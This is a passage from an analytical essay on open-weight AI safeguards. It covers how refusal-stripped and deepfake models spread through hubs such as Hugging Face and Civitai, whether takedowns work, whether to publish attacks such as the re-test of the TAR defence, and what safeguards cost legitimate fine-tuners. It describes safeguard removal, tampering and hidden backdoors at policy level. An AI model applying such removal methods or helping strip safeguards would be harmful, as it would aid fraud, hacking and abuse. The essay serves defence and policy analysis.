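A model that anyone can download may still be too large for most people to run. Solaiman and colleagues estimated in early 2025 that the processors needed to run Meta's largest Llama model would cost at least $200,000, and those for DeepSeek's V3 about $256,000. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. According to Commey, Moonshot recommends at least 64 data-centre processors to run it. At the price of an H200, 64 processors would cost about $2 million.

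The models that people modify and share are mostly much smaller. In the 10a Labs survey, 41% had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, a size that a laptop or gaming computer can handle. So for now, the open-weight models that casual users are most likely to run at home are not the most dangerous ones. But smaller models keep improving, and developers often train them to imitate large ones. Solaiman and colleagues mention an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1 that runs on a personal computer.

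A model's size is also a better barrier to mass hacking than to advice on weapons, because mass hacking takes more computing time. Renting 64 processors at $3 to $6 an hour each would cost about $190 to $380 an hour. A criminal who wants agents to attack thousands of companies around the clock would run up a large bill, while someone who wants help with a failed laboratory procedure might need only a few hours, for perhaps $1,000. Size would be a stronger barrier to weapons advice if the attacker couldn't find a company willing to rent him the processors.

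Ease of use seems to affect casual demand more than the number of modified models does. New GitHub programs built on uncensored models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began in mid-2025, months before the automated tool appeared and around when software for running models at home made uncensored models easy to install. 10a Labs classed 411 of the programs, or 25%, as openly malicious. The programs averaged only about seven user endorsements each, so many probably had few users.

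Others connect a model to a service that people already know. At least 110 of the programs mention the messaging app Telegram, where someone with no technical skill can talk to an uncensored model as if it were another contact. As with the "nudifying" apps, someone else provides the hardware that runs the model.

Poor quality can also limit the value of a shared copy. An earlier study by Sokhansanj, which 10a Labs cites, found that uncensored models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests, so even models advertised as unrestricted often refuse. A user will notice a refusal and can try another copy, but is less likely to notice a wrong answer, as novices in Active Site's laboratory trial found when models gave them faulty DNA sequences.

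This matters most when someone claims to have restored dangerous knowledge to a model. A casual user can't tell a good virology model from a bad one, and the few who can tell have less need of it. An uploader may exaggerate, make honest mistakes or sabotage the model. Casper and colleagues warn that when a model passes from person to person, any of them can introduce harmful behaviour, including hidden backdoors. This endangers legitimate users, but it also gives criminals a reason to distrust what they download.

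Distrust should weaken over time, though, because popular copies acquire reputations. This already happens on the child-abuse forums where users thank a trusted maker thousands of times. A biological weapons model would gain a reputation less easily, because hardly anyone could test one and report the result without dying or going to prison.

Some harms also require new work for each target, as celebrity deepfakes traditionally did. A shared model may give attackers hacking skills, but each attacker must still find a way into a particular organisation.

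How far a break spreads also depends on how people are connected. Biddle and colleagues argued that even an easily cracked system works well if users form isolated groups, because each group then needs its own expert to crack it. But most people belong to several groups, so popular files gradually spread between them. Hidden forums for modified models are likewise only semi-private, and one member can make a break public by reposting a file elsewhere.

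### Breaks that stay private

Secretive groups that remove a safeguard have little reason to publish the result. A state programme would lose its advantage by sharing it, and might reveal what it was working on. A criminal gang might sell access but would not want to help its competitors. If a group keeps the result private, the harm is limited to what that group can do with the model. That harm is small for a typical fraudster but could be enormous for a competent weapons programme.

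Sharing makes hobbyists more important, but it doesn't make these groups less dangerous. In the worked example, the safeguard that cut the chance of a published break to 12% left each of the three state attempts with the same 90% chance of success. A developer who fears such a state would still have to withhold the weights.

A private break can still leak. An employee may take a copy, a rival may steal one, or a group may fall apart and leave its files behind. The 1% chance of sharing in the example is perhaps best understood as the chance of such a leak. A leak from a well-funded programme could also be worse than a hobbyist's upload, because the programme may have added specialist knowledge that a hobbyist could not.

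Private breaks also make a safeguard's record hard to interpret. In the example, three state attempts a year, each with a 90% chance of success, would produce 2.7 breaks a year on average. The chance that at least one state breaks the safeguard within a year is about 93%, while the chance that a state's break becomes public is under 3%. If three years pass without a published break, the developer has some evidence that hobbyists find the safeguard difficult, but almost none about whether a state has removed it.

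## Whether model hubs can limit sharing by taking models down

When someone removes a model's safeguards and publishes the modified copy, casual users can use it only if they can find it, and a model hub is the obvious place to look. If the hub deletes the copy, a fraudster or a teenager has to remove the safeguards himself or give up. Takedowns have seldom had this effect so far, because hubs mostly act after someone complains, when other people have already copied the file. They should work better against apps that a hub runs on its own computers, and against models whose safeguards are so hard to remove that modified copies rarely appear.

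### What the hubs forbid

Hugging Face, the largest hub, hosted over 2.9 million models in July 2026, according to *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin's (2026) audit for the European nonprofit AI Forensics. Its content policy prohibits sexual content made without explicit consent and any sexual content involving minors. It also prohibits models designed to disrupt computer systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. The hacking rule therefore depends on what the maker designed the model to do, so removing a model's refusals doesn't clearly break it. The company can also judge models case by case, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*.

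Since May 2025, Civitai's rule for deepfakes has banned models that imitate real people, whatever the maker's purpose.

GitHub mainly hosts code, including programs that modify or run AI models. Its policy *Synthetic media and AI tools* bans projects designed for or promoting the creation of child abuse material, violent extremist propaganda or sexual images of people without their consent. GitHub considers context such as a project's marketing, its documentation and the sites it links to. A program that strips refusals from language models is allowed under this policy unless its makers promote it for one of those three uses.

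Hugging Face leaves much of the detection to others. In July 2025, its head of communications told the news site Transformer that staff were always working to identify forbidden content, and invited people to report it. She did not answer when asked whether the company was looking for deepfake models itself, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. The hub does have files scanned for malicious code, according to *Hugging Face*, a page by the Australian online safety regulator eSafety. The scan protects downloaders from infected files but doesn't check whether a model would help them infect other people's computers.

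Uploaders can also put a model behind a gate, so that people must ask for access, but this may restrict little. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) examines how easily refusals can be removed from ten language models. Other people had already published refusal-free versions of nine of them. The author put the modified versions of the tenth behind a gate that approves everyone automatically. The gate requires an account and passes on the applicant's contact details, so it records who asked for the weights without limiting who gets them. This could deter someone afraid of leaving a trace. Manual approval would be stricter, but an uploader who wants a hacking model to spread has no reason to turn anyone away.

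Age limits and adult-content labels are weaker still. An age check on the download page doesn't stop a 15-year-old from getting the file from a friend. Labels can even help people find tools they should not have. Bouchaud and Semenzin found that a simple search for demos tagged "not safe for work" brought up tools for undressing people in photographs.

### One hacking model removed, others left

In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a GLM-5.3 derivative that its maker had marketed for offensive hacking. A month later, Stokel-Walker found that the same account still offered an "unrestricted" version of Kimi K3.1 Pro and, behind an access gate, another GLM-5.3 derivative with most of its refusals removed. That derivative refused only 7.5% of harmful requests in the maker's own tests. Other accounts still openly advertised models for hacking. The makers of one said they had tested its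 ability to produce working ransomware and keyloggers (programs that record what a victim types). Hugging Face did not explain why it had removed one model and kept the others.

If a hub decides which models to take down by their labels, an uploader can comply by changing the label. Beginners might then have more trouble finding the model, but its abilities would be the same for anyone who did find it. To apply its purpose rule properly, a hub would have to look at the training data or test the model, which is a lot of work for more than 6,500 stripped models.

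Even removing every GLM-5.3 derivative from model hubs would have achieved little. Takedowns can at best restore the original model's protection, and a casual user can get past the refusals of GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro without modifying either model.

The wording of Hugging Face's rules is less of an excuse for leaving up models that make sexual deepfakes. Transformer's July 2025 article described dozens of models on the site made to produce pornographic images of female celebrities. One imitated an actress as a teenager and had been online for almost five months. After the journalists sent links, Hugging Face removed only some of the models and left the most prolific uploaders' accounts open. In June 2026, Transformer's Shakeel Hashim reported that Hugging Face was hosting nudification tools that targeted a former Trump cabinet official and other senior American politicians.

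### What came back after Civitai's ban

Civitai carried out a much larger purge in spring 2025. Under pressure from its card payment processors, it banned several kinds of extreme content. It also stopped people earning money from content depicting real people and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. In May it banned models of real people, citing the payment processors and new laws in the United States and Europe. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* predicted that this ban would significantly hamper the making of non-consensual pornography, "at least temporarily".

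The ban reversed the earlier policy of Civitai, which had even run a leaderboard for makers of celebrity models. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) surveyed 221,304 items on the site and found that 33,804 of them, about 15%, imitated real people. By the end of 2024, the average model in the "Celebrity" sample that Hawkins and colleagues studied had about 430 downloads, so by the time of the ban many people could have put a deleted model back online.

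Civitai gave uploaders a short period before it deleted their models of real people, and archivists used the time to copy the models. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that a chat group with hundreds of members moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, partly with software that uploaded them in batches. The group gave the models names such as "Test model" and built a separate website where people could look up a deleted model and find its new location.

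Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, so the copies found on Hugging Face that July amounted to about a tenth of them, which is low enough to suggest that the purge did some good. But the archivists were still adding models, others may have moved their copies elsewhere, and people probably saved the popular models first. Nobody has measured how many fewer images people made because of the purge.

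Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) report a bleaker figure in *From Celebrities to Anyone*. They collected six weeks of posts from early 2026 on a message board on the anonymous forum 4chan where people request sexual images of real women and men. Of the models that users shared there, 63% had disappeared from their original hub at least once but were still available for download. Cui and colleagues conclude that hubs should stop such models from being published. The 63% overstates how often takedowns fail, because people do not share links to models that are no longer available anywhere. It does show that an organised community could keep sharing models after the original hub took them down.

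Hugging Face could have blocked many of the re-uploads from Civitai. Every file has a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from its contents, and 404 Media's reporter found the copies using a list of fingerprints from Wagner and Cetinic. A hub could check each new upload against such a list, but this would catch only exact copies. Compressing a model changes its fingerprint, so the check would miss most of the compressed text models that 10a Labs counted unless the hub listed every version separately.

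Closing accounts might do more than deleting files. Transformer found that a few users had uploaded much of the Civitai collection to Hugging Face. A few accounts also hold many of the compressed text models. One of the three largest in the 10a Labs survey has since disappeared from the hub, along with its 936 copies, 11% of the total. If the other two disappeared, about 3,960 compressed copies would remain, still slightly more than one for each original model. Closing those two accounts would also be unfair to many users. One of them has published more than 26,000 models, nearly all ordinary, and its owner seems to have compressed the uncensored ones incidentally.

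A hub's ban on models that imitate real people is also becoming less relevant. Cui and colleagues found that 56% of the sexual images and videos on the 4chan board showed people who were not celebrities, whereas non-celebrities made up under 5% of targets in earlier research. Some of the difference arises because the earlier studies looked at places that favoured celebrities. But abusers who can work from a single photograph don't need a model of a particular person, so deleting such models doesn't stop them from targeting a classmate.

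### How quickly a hub has to act

Whether takedowns keep a model out of casual users' reach depends on how often new copies appear and how long each one stays up. Suppose copies of a modified model appear on a hub at an average rate of *r* a year, counting both re-uploads and fresh breaks, and each stays online for an average of *T* years. If they appear independently, the average number online at any moment is *rT*, and the share of the time when there is none is

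exp(−*rT*)

For illustration, the table assumes that someone uploads a new copy once a week on average. Five months is roughly how long the model of the teenage actress had been online when Transformer found it.

| Average time before removal | Average number of copies online | Share of time with no copy online |
|---|---|---|
| Five months | 22 | Almost none |
| One week | 1 | 37% |
| One day | 0.14 | 87% |

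A hub that takes months to remove copies of a model does almost nothing to limit sharing. Removing copies within a day makes the model hard to get for anyone acting on impulse, but a patient user who checked every day would usually find a copy within a week or two, and one copy is enough. That delay would hardly matter to someone planning a biological weapon over two years.

If the safeguard were much harder to remove, so that a new copy appeared only once a year, taking each copy down within a week would keep the hub clear 98% of the time. Even taking it down after five months would keep the hub clear 66% of the time. Takedowns therefore do the most good for models that already have a strong safeguard. Refusal training is so easy to undo that a hobbyist can replace a deleted copy even if no archivist restores it.

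The formula covers only one hub. If a second hub never removes anything, casual users can go there. Blocking pirate sites in Britain likewise worked only when it covered many sites at once. Payment firms can have a similarly broad effect, because many sites depend on the same few companies. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that Tensor.Art, another site for sharing image models, also restricted sexual content and models of celebrities, and concludes that makers were running out of easy places to host them. But unlike blocking a pirate site, which cuts visitors off from films they have not yet watched, removing a model does not stop people who have already downloaded it from using it for as long as they like.

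Large files are harder to share. An add-on that imitates one person usually takes up well under a gigabyte, and people can send it in a chat. A model with 700 billion parameters takes up about 700 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, so a hundred downloads mean 70 terabytes of traffic that somebody has to pay for. File-sharing networks can spread that cost among their users, but they are slower and less convenient than a hub. Takedowns may therefore hinder people who want the most capable language models more than they hindered Civitai's archivists. I know of no test of this, even though those models matter most for hacking and weapons.

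### Apps that run on the hub

Hugging Face also hosts "Spaces", small apps that let anyone run a model in a web browser. Many of their users never download a model. On 25 June 2026 Bouchaud and Semenzin's team collected the most popular Spaces for 14 kinds of task and had a language model read the code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% checked their output for forbidden content, and none checked the requests or the pictures that users uploaded. The team then tested the models behind nine leading image-editing Spaces on an AI-generated picture of a woman. Seven returned an undressed version in response to a plain request.

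To find out what people wanted from such apps, the team set up image-editing Spaces that recorded each request and returned an error message. In a week they received 1,081 different requests. About 73% were sexual, and 83% of those, or roughly 650, sought to undress or sexualise the person in the picture. Around 50 involved a minor. These numbers are approximate because an AI model sorted the requests and the team checked only some by hand. Some of the pictures may also have shown people who do not exist. Still, the team had not advertised its Spaces for sexual images or otherwise tried to attract these users.

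Removing a Space is much more effective than removing a file. The app stops working for everybody, as a booter does when the police seize its servers, and its users have no copy to keep using. But someone can open a replacement with the same model, so the hub still has to find new ones quickly. According to a letter from Senator Maggie Hassan that the Joint Economic Committee (2026) published, Hugging Face reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers had adopted, but said it could not technically filter requests or scan outputs across the whole platform. A week later, AI Forensics announced a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can produce such images. Both claims may be true, since testing each app once takes far less work than inspecting every picture it makes, though the hub would have to repeat the test whenever the app's owner changed it.

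### Whether missing refusals prove a harmful purpose

A hub could run a similar test on language models by sending each new derivative a hundred harmful requests and counting the refusals. It could then ban every model that complied, whatever its maker called it. Renting processors for an hour would cost under $40, even for a model as large as GLM-5.3.

The objection is that people may have legitimate uses for a model without refusals. "It turns a model into an answering machine," says Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed a tool for removing refusals. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese report on Stokel-Walker's findings, says Weidmann attributes most of the demand to legitimate research. The programs that 10a Labs found on GitHub do not support his claim, since the largest group were general chatbots, but they also do not show that most users are criminals. 10a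 Labs classed 75% of the programs as ambiguous, and 16% of all the programs were cybersecurity tools, which defenders also use.

A ban on models that lack refusals would also cover models that nobody has tampered with. Developers often release a "base" version of a model right after pretraining, before training it to refuse anything, and researchers routinely build on these versions. The hub could exempt them and ban only models whose makers had removed refusals, but it would then treat equally compliant models differently.

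Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that unrestricted models are useful to people who look for security flaws. But Stokel-Walker reports that he considers making such a model available to everyone a different matter from a determined criminal removing safeguards for himself. His argument is stronger because refusals are easy to remove. A machine-learning researcher who needs a model that doesn't refuse can make one privately in an evening, so a ban on public copies would hardly affect him, while a casual user may have no other way to get one. The ban would be harder on a security analyst who knows nothing about fine-tuning.

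Andrew Arditi, whose research on how models refuse helped make the removal methods possible, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn" and would like a middle way that lets people customise models without removing every safeguard. A hub could move in that direction by treating derivatives differently according to which refusals they keep. It could leave alone a model that swears and writes erotica but still refuses to help with weapons, and require users to get its approval, rather than the uploader's, to access one that refuses nothing. This would give hobbyists a reason to remove only the refusals that annoy them. The hub would also have to vet security professionals and researchers, and nothing in the audit or the Transformer articles suggests that Hugging Face has had the staff or the inclination to do that.

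### Laws and a new owner

The European Union's ban on nudification tools has applied since 2 December 2026. Bouchaud and Semenzin describe it as covering AI systems designed to make sexual images of people without their consent, systems that lack reasonable safeguards against this, and AI-made child abuse material. The second category could matter a great deal to hubs, because it does not depend on the maker's purpose, and nearly all the Spaces in the audit lacked safeguards. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, doubts that a ban aimed at apps will reach tools hosted on a hub. The ban more plausibly covers a Space, which is a working service, than a file of weights, which does nothing until somebody runs it. No court has had time to rule on the question, because the ban is only days old. The ban also does not remove existing images, and victims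 still have to report them to each platform, as CaraComp's *EU AI Act Deepfakes* (2026) points out.

British and American law has concentrated on the images. When Transformer reviewed the law in July 2025, sharing sexual images without consent was illegal in both countries and Britain was about to outlaw making them, but neither country had explicitly banned distributing the tools. Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, proposed up to five years in prison for making, possessing or supplying an AI tool designed to create child abuse images. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid complaint from the person it shows, but it does not require them to remove the models that generate such images. In her July 2026 letter, Senator Hassan asked Hugging Face how many such tools it had found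 and how many it had removed, but her questions did not legally oblige the company to remove any.

Laws against sharing may also lead some people to make deepfake porn privately. Open Measures' *4chan Users Are Sharing Tools and Tips for Homebrewing AI Deepfake Porn* reports that some users were learning to do this as the legal risks of sharing grew. This still harms victims, but it reduces the supply to people who can only download.

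Card companies could force Civitai to act because the site depended on them. They probably have less influence over Hugging Face, especially since its purchase by Nvidia, the leading maker of AI processors. Regulators may have more influence. The European ban carries fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company of Nvidia's size, 7% would be billions of euros.

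## Whether to publish attacks that break safeguards

Researchers who break a safeguard must decide how much to publish. Announcing that the safeguard fails usually does more good than harm, because developers and their customers stop relying on it. Publishing a working attack is riskier if people have already downloaded the model, because nobody can fix their copies.

### How disclosure works for software

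Security researchers handle flaws in ordinary software through coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the company that makes the program and sets a deadline for fixing it. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days. If the company fixes the flaw in time, the team waits another 30 days so that users can install the patch, then publishes the technical details. If the company misses the deadline, the team publishes the details anyway, which gives companies a reason to hurry.

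Disclosing a flaw can cause disruption even when a patch exists. In October 2026 researchers disclosed two serious flaws in PHP, the programming language behind roughly seven in ten websites. Wright reports that developers rushed to install the fix, and that businesses and governments around the world took their sites offline while this was done. But once a site had the fix, those two flaws no longer threatened it.

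An open-weight developer can also release a better version of a model, but the attacker would have to install it. A website's owner wants a patch because a break-in would hurt him. A fraudster will keep the old copy because the new version would make his work harder, and any attack that works on the old copy will always work on it.

Private reports are still useful in some situations. Before a release, the developer can change the weights. After the release, a company that has built a product on the model can add its own filter if it learns that the built-in safeguard is weak. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that attackers may use open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. Companies can fix closed models on their own servers, so a researcher whose attack also works on closed models has a good reason to tell those companies and wait before publishing.

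### Five things a researcher could publish

"Publishing an attack" can mean anything from one sentence to a finished model, and each version helps different people.

| What the researcher publishes | What defenders gain | Which attackers it helps |
|---|---|---|
| That the safeguard fails | They stop relying on it | Skilled groups, which learn that an attempt is worthwhile |
| How much effort it took | They can compare it with the design target | Skilled groups, which can plan a budget |
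| The method | They can build and test a better defence | Hobbyist modifiers with time to reproduce it |
| Working code | They can check the result exactly | Most hobbyists, and casual users with a capable AI agent |
| The modified model | Very little more | Anyone who can run it |

Makers of burglar-resistant safes disclose only the first two. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the TL-15 rating, which certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A shopkeeper can choose a safe on that basis without knowing what the expert did. OpenAI disclosed more about gpt-oss by describing how it had trained the model to be harmful, but it kept the resulting versions private.

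Withholding the method of an attack makes claims about it harder to check. A company that sells closed models might exaggerate the weakness of an open competitor, and an open-weight developer might dismiss a genuine finding as exaggeration. A government institute or another laboratory could reproduce the attack in private and confirm what it cost.

### The re-test of TAR

Qi and colleagues, at Princeton University and Google, examined two defences meant to survive fine-tuning, TAR and RepNoise. TAR's designers had claimed, in an early version of their paper, that it resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning and that they had tested it against 28 attacks. Rosati and colleagues, who designed RepNoise, had reported that a model protected by it still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

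Qi and colleagues began with the designers' own tests, using the weights and code the designers had released. The test for TAR was a four-option exam on biology relevant to weapons, on which guessing scores 25%. TAR's designers had reported that two of three attacks recovered nothing and that the third brought the score to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times. The reported figures fell within the range they saw, but the best run of each attack scored above 60%, close to the model's score before it had any safeguard. In two of the three settings they tried for RepNoise, the most harmful of five runs was about as bad as with no defence.

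The designers had reported real results, but a single run is weak evidence of how well a safeguard resists an attacker who can keep trying until an attempt works.

The way TAR's designers summarised their results also made the safeguard look stronger. Their main figure was an average over all 28 attacks, 20 of which were variations on one approach with the same data. The designers found that two of the 28 largely broke the safeguard, and a real attacker would use one of those two, but they hardly moved the average. For example, if 26 attacks leave the score at 25% and two raise it to 60%, the average is 27.5%, which looks like success.

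TAR's designers also released a second version of the protected model, which Qi and colleagues used for most of their tests at the designers' request. The first version had seemed to lose its dangerous knowledge but still revealed some of it when the testers rephrased their questions. The second version no longer did this, but it refused harmless biology questions too often. Both versions were available on Hugging Face when Qi and colleagues wrote. That hardly matters for a small research model, but if the model could help build a weapon, attackers would download whichever version had weaker safeguards.

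The two sides seem to have stayed on good terms. Qi and colleagues checked with both sets of designers that they had reproduced the defences correctly, and credited them with an early effort on a hard problem. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* thanks five of the re-testers for useful discussions. Both papers appeared at ICLR 2025. By then, TAR's abstract claimed resistance only to hundreds of steps, though it is unclear whether the re-test was the reason.

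Other researchers extended the re-testing to six defences in *A Few Steps Further* (2026), which tracked how harmful each model became as the attack went on. Earlier papers had often reported results at only one stopping point. *TamperBench* cites the dispute as a case in which unreliable tests led to "contested and overturned conclusions". In response, it provides a public toolkit that runs a standard set of attacks on a model with a single script.

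Qi and colleagues also published their code, which was fairly easy to defend. An 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 is unlikely to give anyone much help with a weapon, and few people were relying on TAR. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025 and found no mention of tamper-resistant training.

### What developers learn from a published break

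The claims about TAR mattered beyond research because officials were starting to consider durable safeguards as a way to manage open-weight models. Qi and colleagues point to 2024 draft guidance from NIST, the American standards agency. An overstated result could have influenced both rules and decisions about releasing models.

In the earlier example of false assurance, a safeguard raised the chance of release from 50% to 80%. If it prevents only 10% of the harm instead of the expected 60%, harm rises by 44% instead of falling by 36%. A re-test published after release comes too late for that model, but it lets the developer correct the mistake before releasing the next one.

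Developers may not discover the problem themselves. Of the ten model families that Casper and colleagues examined, only gpt-oss came with a report of tampering tests. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public evidence that leading open-weight developers tested their models rigorously, and noted that Meta generally gave no figures for the dangerous abilities of its Llama models. Some developers may run tests without reporting them, but their customers can't rely on unpublished results.

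Designers who test their own defence are also tempted to stop once it looks good. This problem had already arisen in research on adversarial examples, which are inputs, such as pictures, changed slightly to make a model misread them. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) traces the history back to 2018, when Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed that a family of defences looked strong because the tests were faulty. The 2026 paper examines a different error, in which testers credit a guardrail with refusals it did not cause. A stronger attack would not expose that error, so other researchers have to see how the designers ran the test.

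### What attackers gain

The case against publishing an attack is that it lets less skilled attackers use an expert's work. How much this matters depends on how long the safeguard would otherwise have lasted.

The stronger of the two invented safeguards used earlier has 0.127 published breaks a year, so the average wait for the first is nearly eight years. If a published method made hobbyists ten times as likely to succeed, the rate would rise to 1.027 and the wait would fall to about one year. For refusal training, with a rate of roughly 52 a year, a tenfold increase would shorten the average wait from a week to 17 hours. Publishing another attack on refusal training therefore does the public very little harm, while publishing one on a strong safeguard could take away years of protection. But developers are also most likely to trust a strong safeguard too much, so they have more need to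 hear that it fails.

Keeping an attack secret only helps until somebody else finds it, which may take weeks if the attack is simple. O'Brien and colleagues knew of two independent tests that had found TAR weak, so suppressing one of them would not have protected anyone for long. An attack that took specialists a year to develop is a better candidate for secrecy. If researchers are unsure, they have some reason to wait, because they can't undo publication.

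Many researchers compromise by describing the method but withholding the code. AI agents are making this less effective. The essay *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that if a model can do the engineering for an attacker, tamper resistance largely becomes a matter of raising the attacker's costs. By the same reasoning, a hobbyist with a good agent may be able to turn a published description into working code, so withholding the code could delay attacks by days instead of the months the researcher hoped for.

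### From a research paper to a free tool

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found that refusal depended on one simple feature of the models' internal activity. They published the finding in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They acknowledged that the finding made refusals slightly easier to remove, but argued that the overall risk changed little because people could already remove them by fine-tuning.

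That argument was reasonable as applied to people who already knew how to fine-tune a model. The larger change seems to have come more than a year later, when another developer released the free tool that automated this kind of removal, and production of refusal-free models rose sharply. Arditi could not have prevented the tool by keeping his own code private, because the published description was enough for others to build on.

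In November 2026 he told Stokel-Walker, "I honestly feel a bit torn". Defenders have used the research too. *TamperBench* includes a defence called ReFAT, which simulates this kind of tampering during training so that the model learns to withstand it. Every model in that benchmark, including the one with ReFAT, failed badly against at least one attack, but ReFAT's designers could hardly have prepared for this kind of tampering if nobody had described it.

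### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns how it works. Only the key should have to stay secret, and it should be easy for users to change. *0%, 45%, or 99%* applies this principle to AI defences to limit what a test may hide from the attacker.

Open-weight developers have little choice but to accept this, because an attacker has the whole model and there is no key to withhold. Rando and colleagues worked out even the list of blocked concepts that Stability AI had kept secret. Others could find TAR's weaknesses so soon because its designers had released their weights and code.

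Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a developer should design and test a safeguard on the assumption that attackers understand it. People sometimes cite the principle as a reason to publish every attack, but it is about the design of the defence, so a tester can accept it and still keep a working attack private.

The principle also fits safeguards against skilled groups better than safeguards against casual users. A safeguard meant to stop skilled groups has failed if it works only until they read about it. One meant to stop casual users already relies on their not knowing how to remove it, so it may serve its purpose for several months even if an expert could explain the removal on one page. Such a delay would be a terrible way to protect military messages, but it can be enough against hacking.

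### Rules in neighbouring fields

Some researchers want to adapt the system for disclosing software flaws to AI. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes standard reports for flaws in AI systems, disclosure programmes that protect researchers from legal action, and better ways to pass a report to everyone whose system it may affect. Passing reports on would be especially useful for open-weight models, because one attack may work on several developers' models and thousands of derivatives. Casper and colleagues write that some major open-weight developers do not consistently promise researchers legal protection, and even put legal or technical obstacles in the way of good-faith testing. Better reporting would help developers with their next model, though it can't repair one they have already released.

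Conferences leave most of the judgement to authors. NeurIPS asks those who release high-risk models or data what safeguards they have in place, and ICLR encourages an ethics statement. In their two-sentence statement, Qi and colleagues say that better safety testing should be a net benefit. USENIX Security, a computer-security conference, requires a discussion of ethics but also expects authors to share their code. Sharing code helps others check the results, but authors who want to withhold an attack have to justify an exception.

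Biology is in some ways a closer comparison than software, because a virus, like an open-weight model after release, can't be patched. In December 2011 an American advisory board asked two journals to leave out details of experiments that had made H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets. Experts who met at the World Health Organization soon afterwards saw no quick way to send those details only to people who needed them. The board reversed its advice in 2012, and the journals published both papers with their methods.

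In 2013, researchers in California described what they took to be a new type of botulinum toxin, but withheld its genetic sequence because they knew of no antitoxin that worked against it. Later research found that an existing antitoxin did. Withholding one detail until a countermeasure exists is also workable for models that could help with hacking, but it suits models that could help with a biological weapon less well, because the countermeasure may never arrive.

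### Before and after release

If the weights are still private, the procedure for disclosing software vulnerabilities needs only a different deadline, the release date, because a fixed 90 days could run out after people had downloaded the model. The researcher reports the attack privately, and the developer either strengthens the safeguard or postpones the release. If the developer releases the model unchanged, the researcher should at least publish that the safeguard fails and the resources needed to break it.

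After a model is released, the decision to publish an attack should depend on whom the developer said the safeguard would stop. If it was meant to stop only casual users, a report that a hobbyist can remove it doesn't contradict the developer's claim, and publishing easy-to-use code would destroy the protection the safeguard does provide. But if the developer claimed it would stop skilled groups, one attack within such a group's budget disproves the claim, and anyone deciding whether to release a similar model needs to know quickly.

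The tester can announce that the attack worked and what it required, for example two specialists, three weeks and $5,000, and give the method privately to developers preparing similar releases. Some skilled groups will reproduce the attack with or without the announcement. Hobbyists are less likely to, and they are the people most likely to upload a modified copy for everyone else. The tester should keep the modified model private if it could help with mass harm, because defenders who have the method would learn almost nothing more from the model.

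When the model poses little danger, or an equally capable one without safeguards is already available, publishing an attack in full does very little harm. Researchers can often meet the first condition by testing a defence on a small model with harmless stand-in knowledge, as Rathi and Radford did with medicine. Publication becomes riskier once a developer uses the same defence in a dangerous model. If a leading open-weight release had relied on TAR in 2024, the code that Qi and colleagues published might also have helped people attack that release, and deciding whether to publish it would have been much harder.

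## What stronger safeguards cost people who fine-tune for legitimate ends

Most people who fine-tune open-weight models mean no harm, but safeguards meant to stop attackers can also hinder legitimate fine-tuning. How much they hinder it depends mostly on the method. Defences added after training have often made models worse or harder to adapt. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss in unrelated subjects when they filtered pretraining data, so filtering mainly affects people who need the removed subject or one close to it.

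### Who fine-tunes, and what they could lose

Lambert and Xu (2026), in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, describe American startups that build coding and legal products on open models because they cannot afford what Anthropic and OpenAI charge. Companies also like the privacy of open models. They argue against legal restrictions and do not count these users, so their essay is better evidence of why companies want open models than of how many do.

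Speakers of a small language can train a model on whatever texts they have, which a large developer may not think worth doing. Academics often fine-tune models because they study the effects of training. Casper and colleagues mention that the release of DeepSeek's R1 let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the best ones. A vaccine laboratory may want a model with detailed knowledge of one family of viruses, and a security team may want one that can assess whether a flaw in its software is exploitable. Content moderators need a model that will read and discuss threats and grooming messages instead of refusing.

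A safeguard can make a model worse at everything, which all these people would notice. It can make fine-tuning slow or unstable even on harmless data, which would hurt the startup and the language community most. It can also remove useful knowledge along with dangerous knowledge, which matters a great deal to the vaccine laboratory but hardly at all to the startup. The developer also has to pay to build and test the safeguard.

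### Trainability

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, the source of the earlier definitions of strong and weak resistance, also sets conditions that protect honest users. One is stability, which means that the protected model does about as well on harmless tasks as the original. Another is trainability, which concerns what happens when someone trains the model further. Let *g*(*t*) be the original model's best score on a harmless task within *t* steps of fine-tuning, and *h*(*t*) the protected model's. The safeguard preserves trainability if

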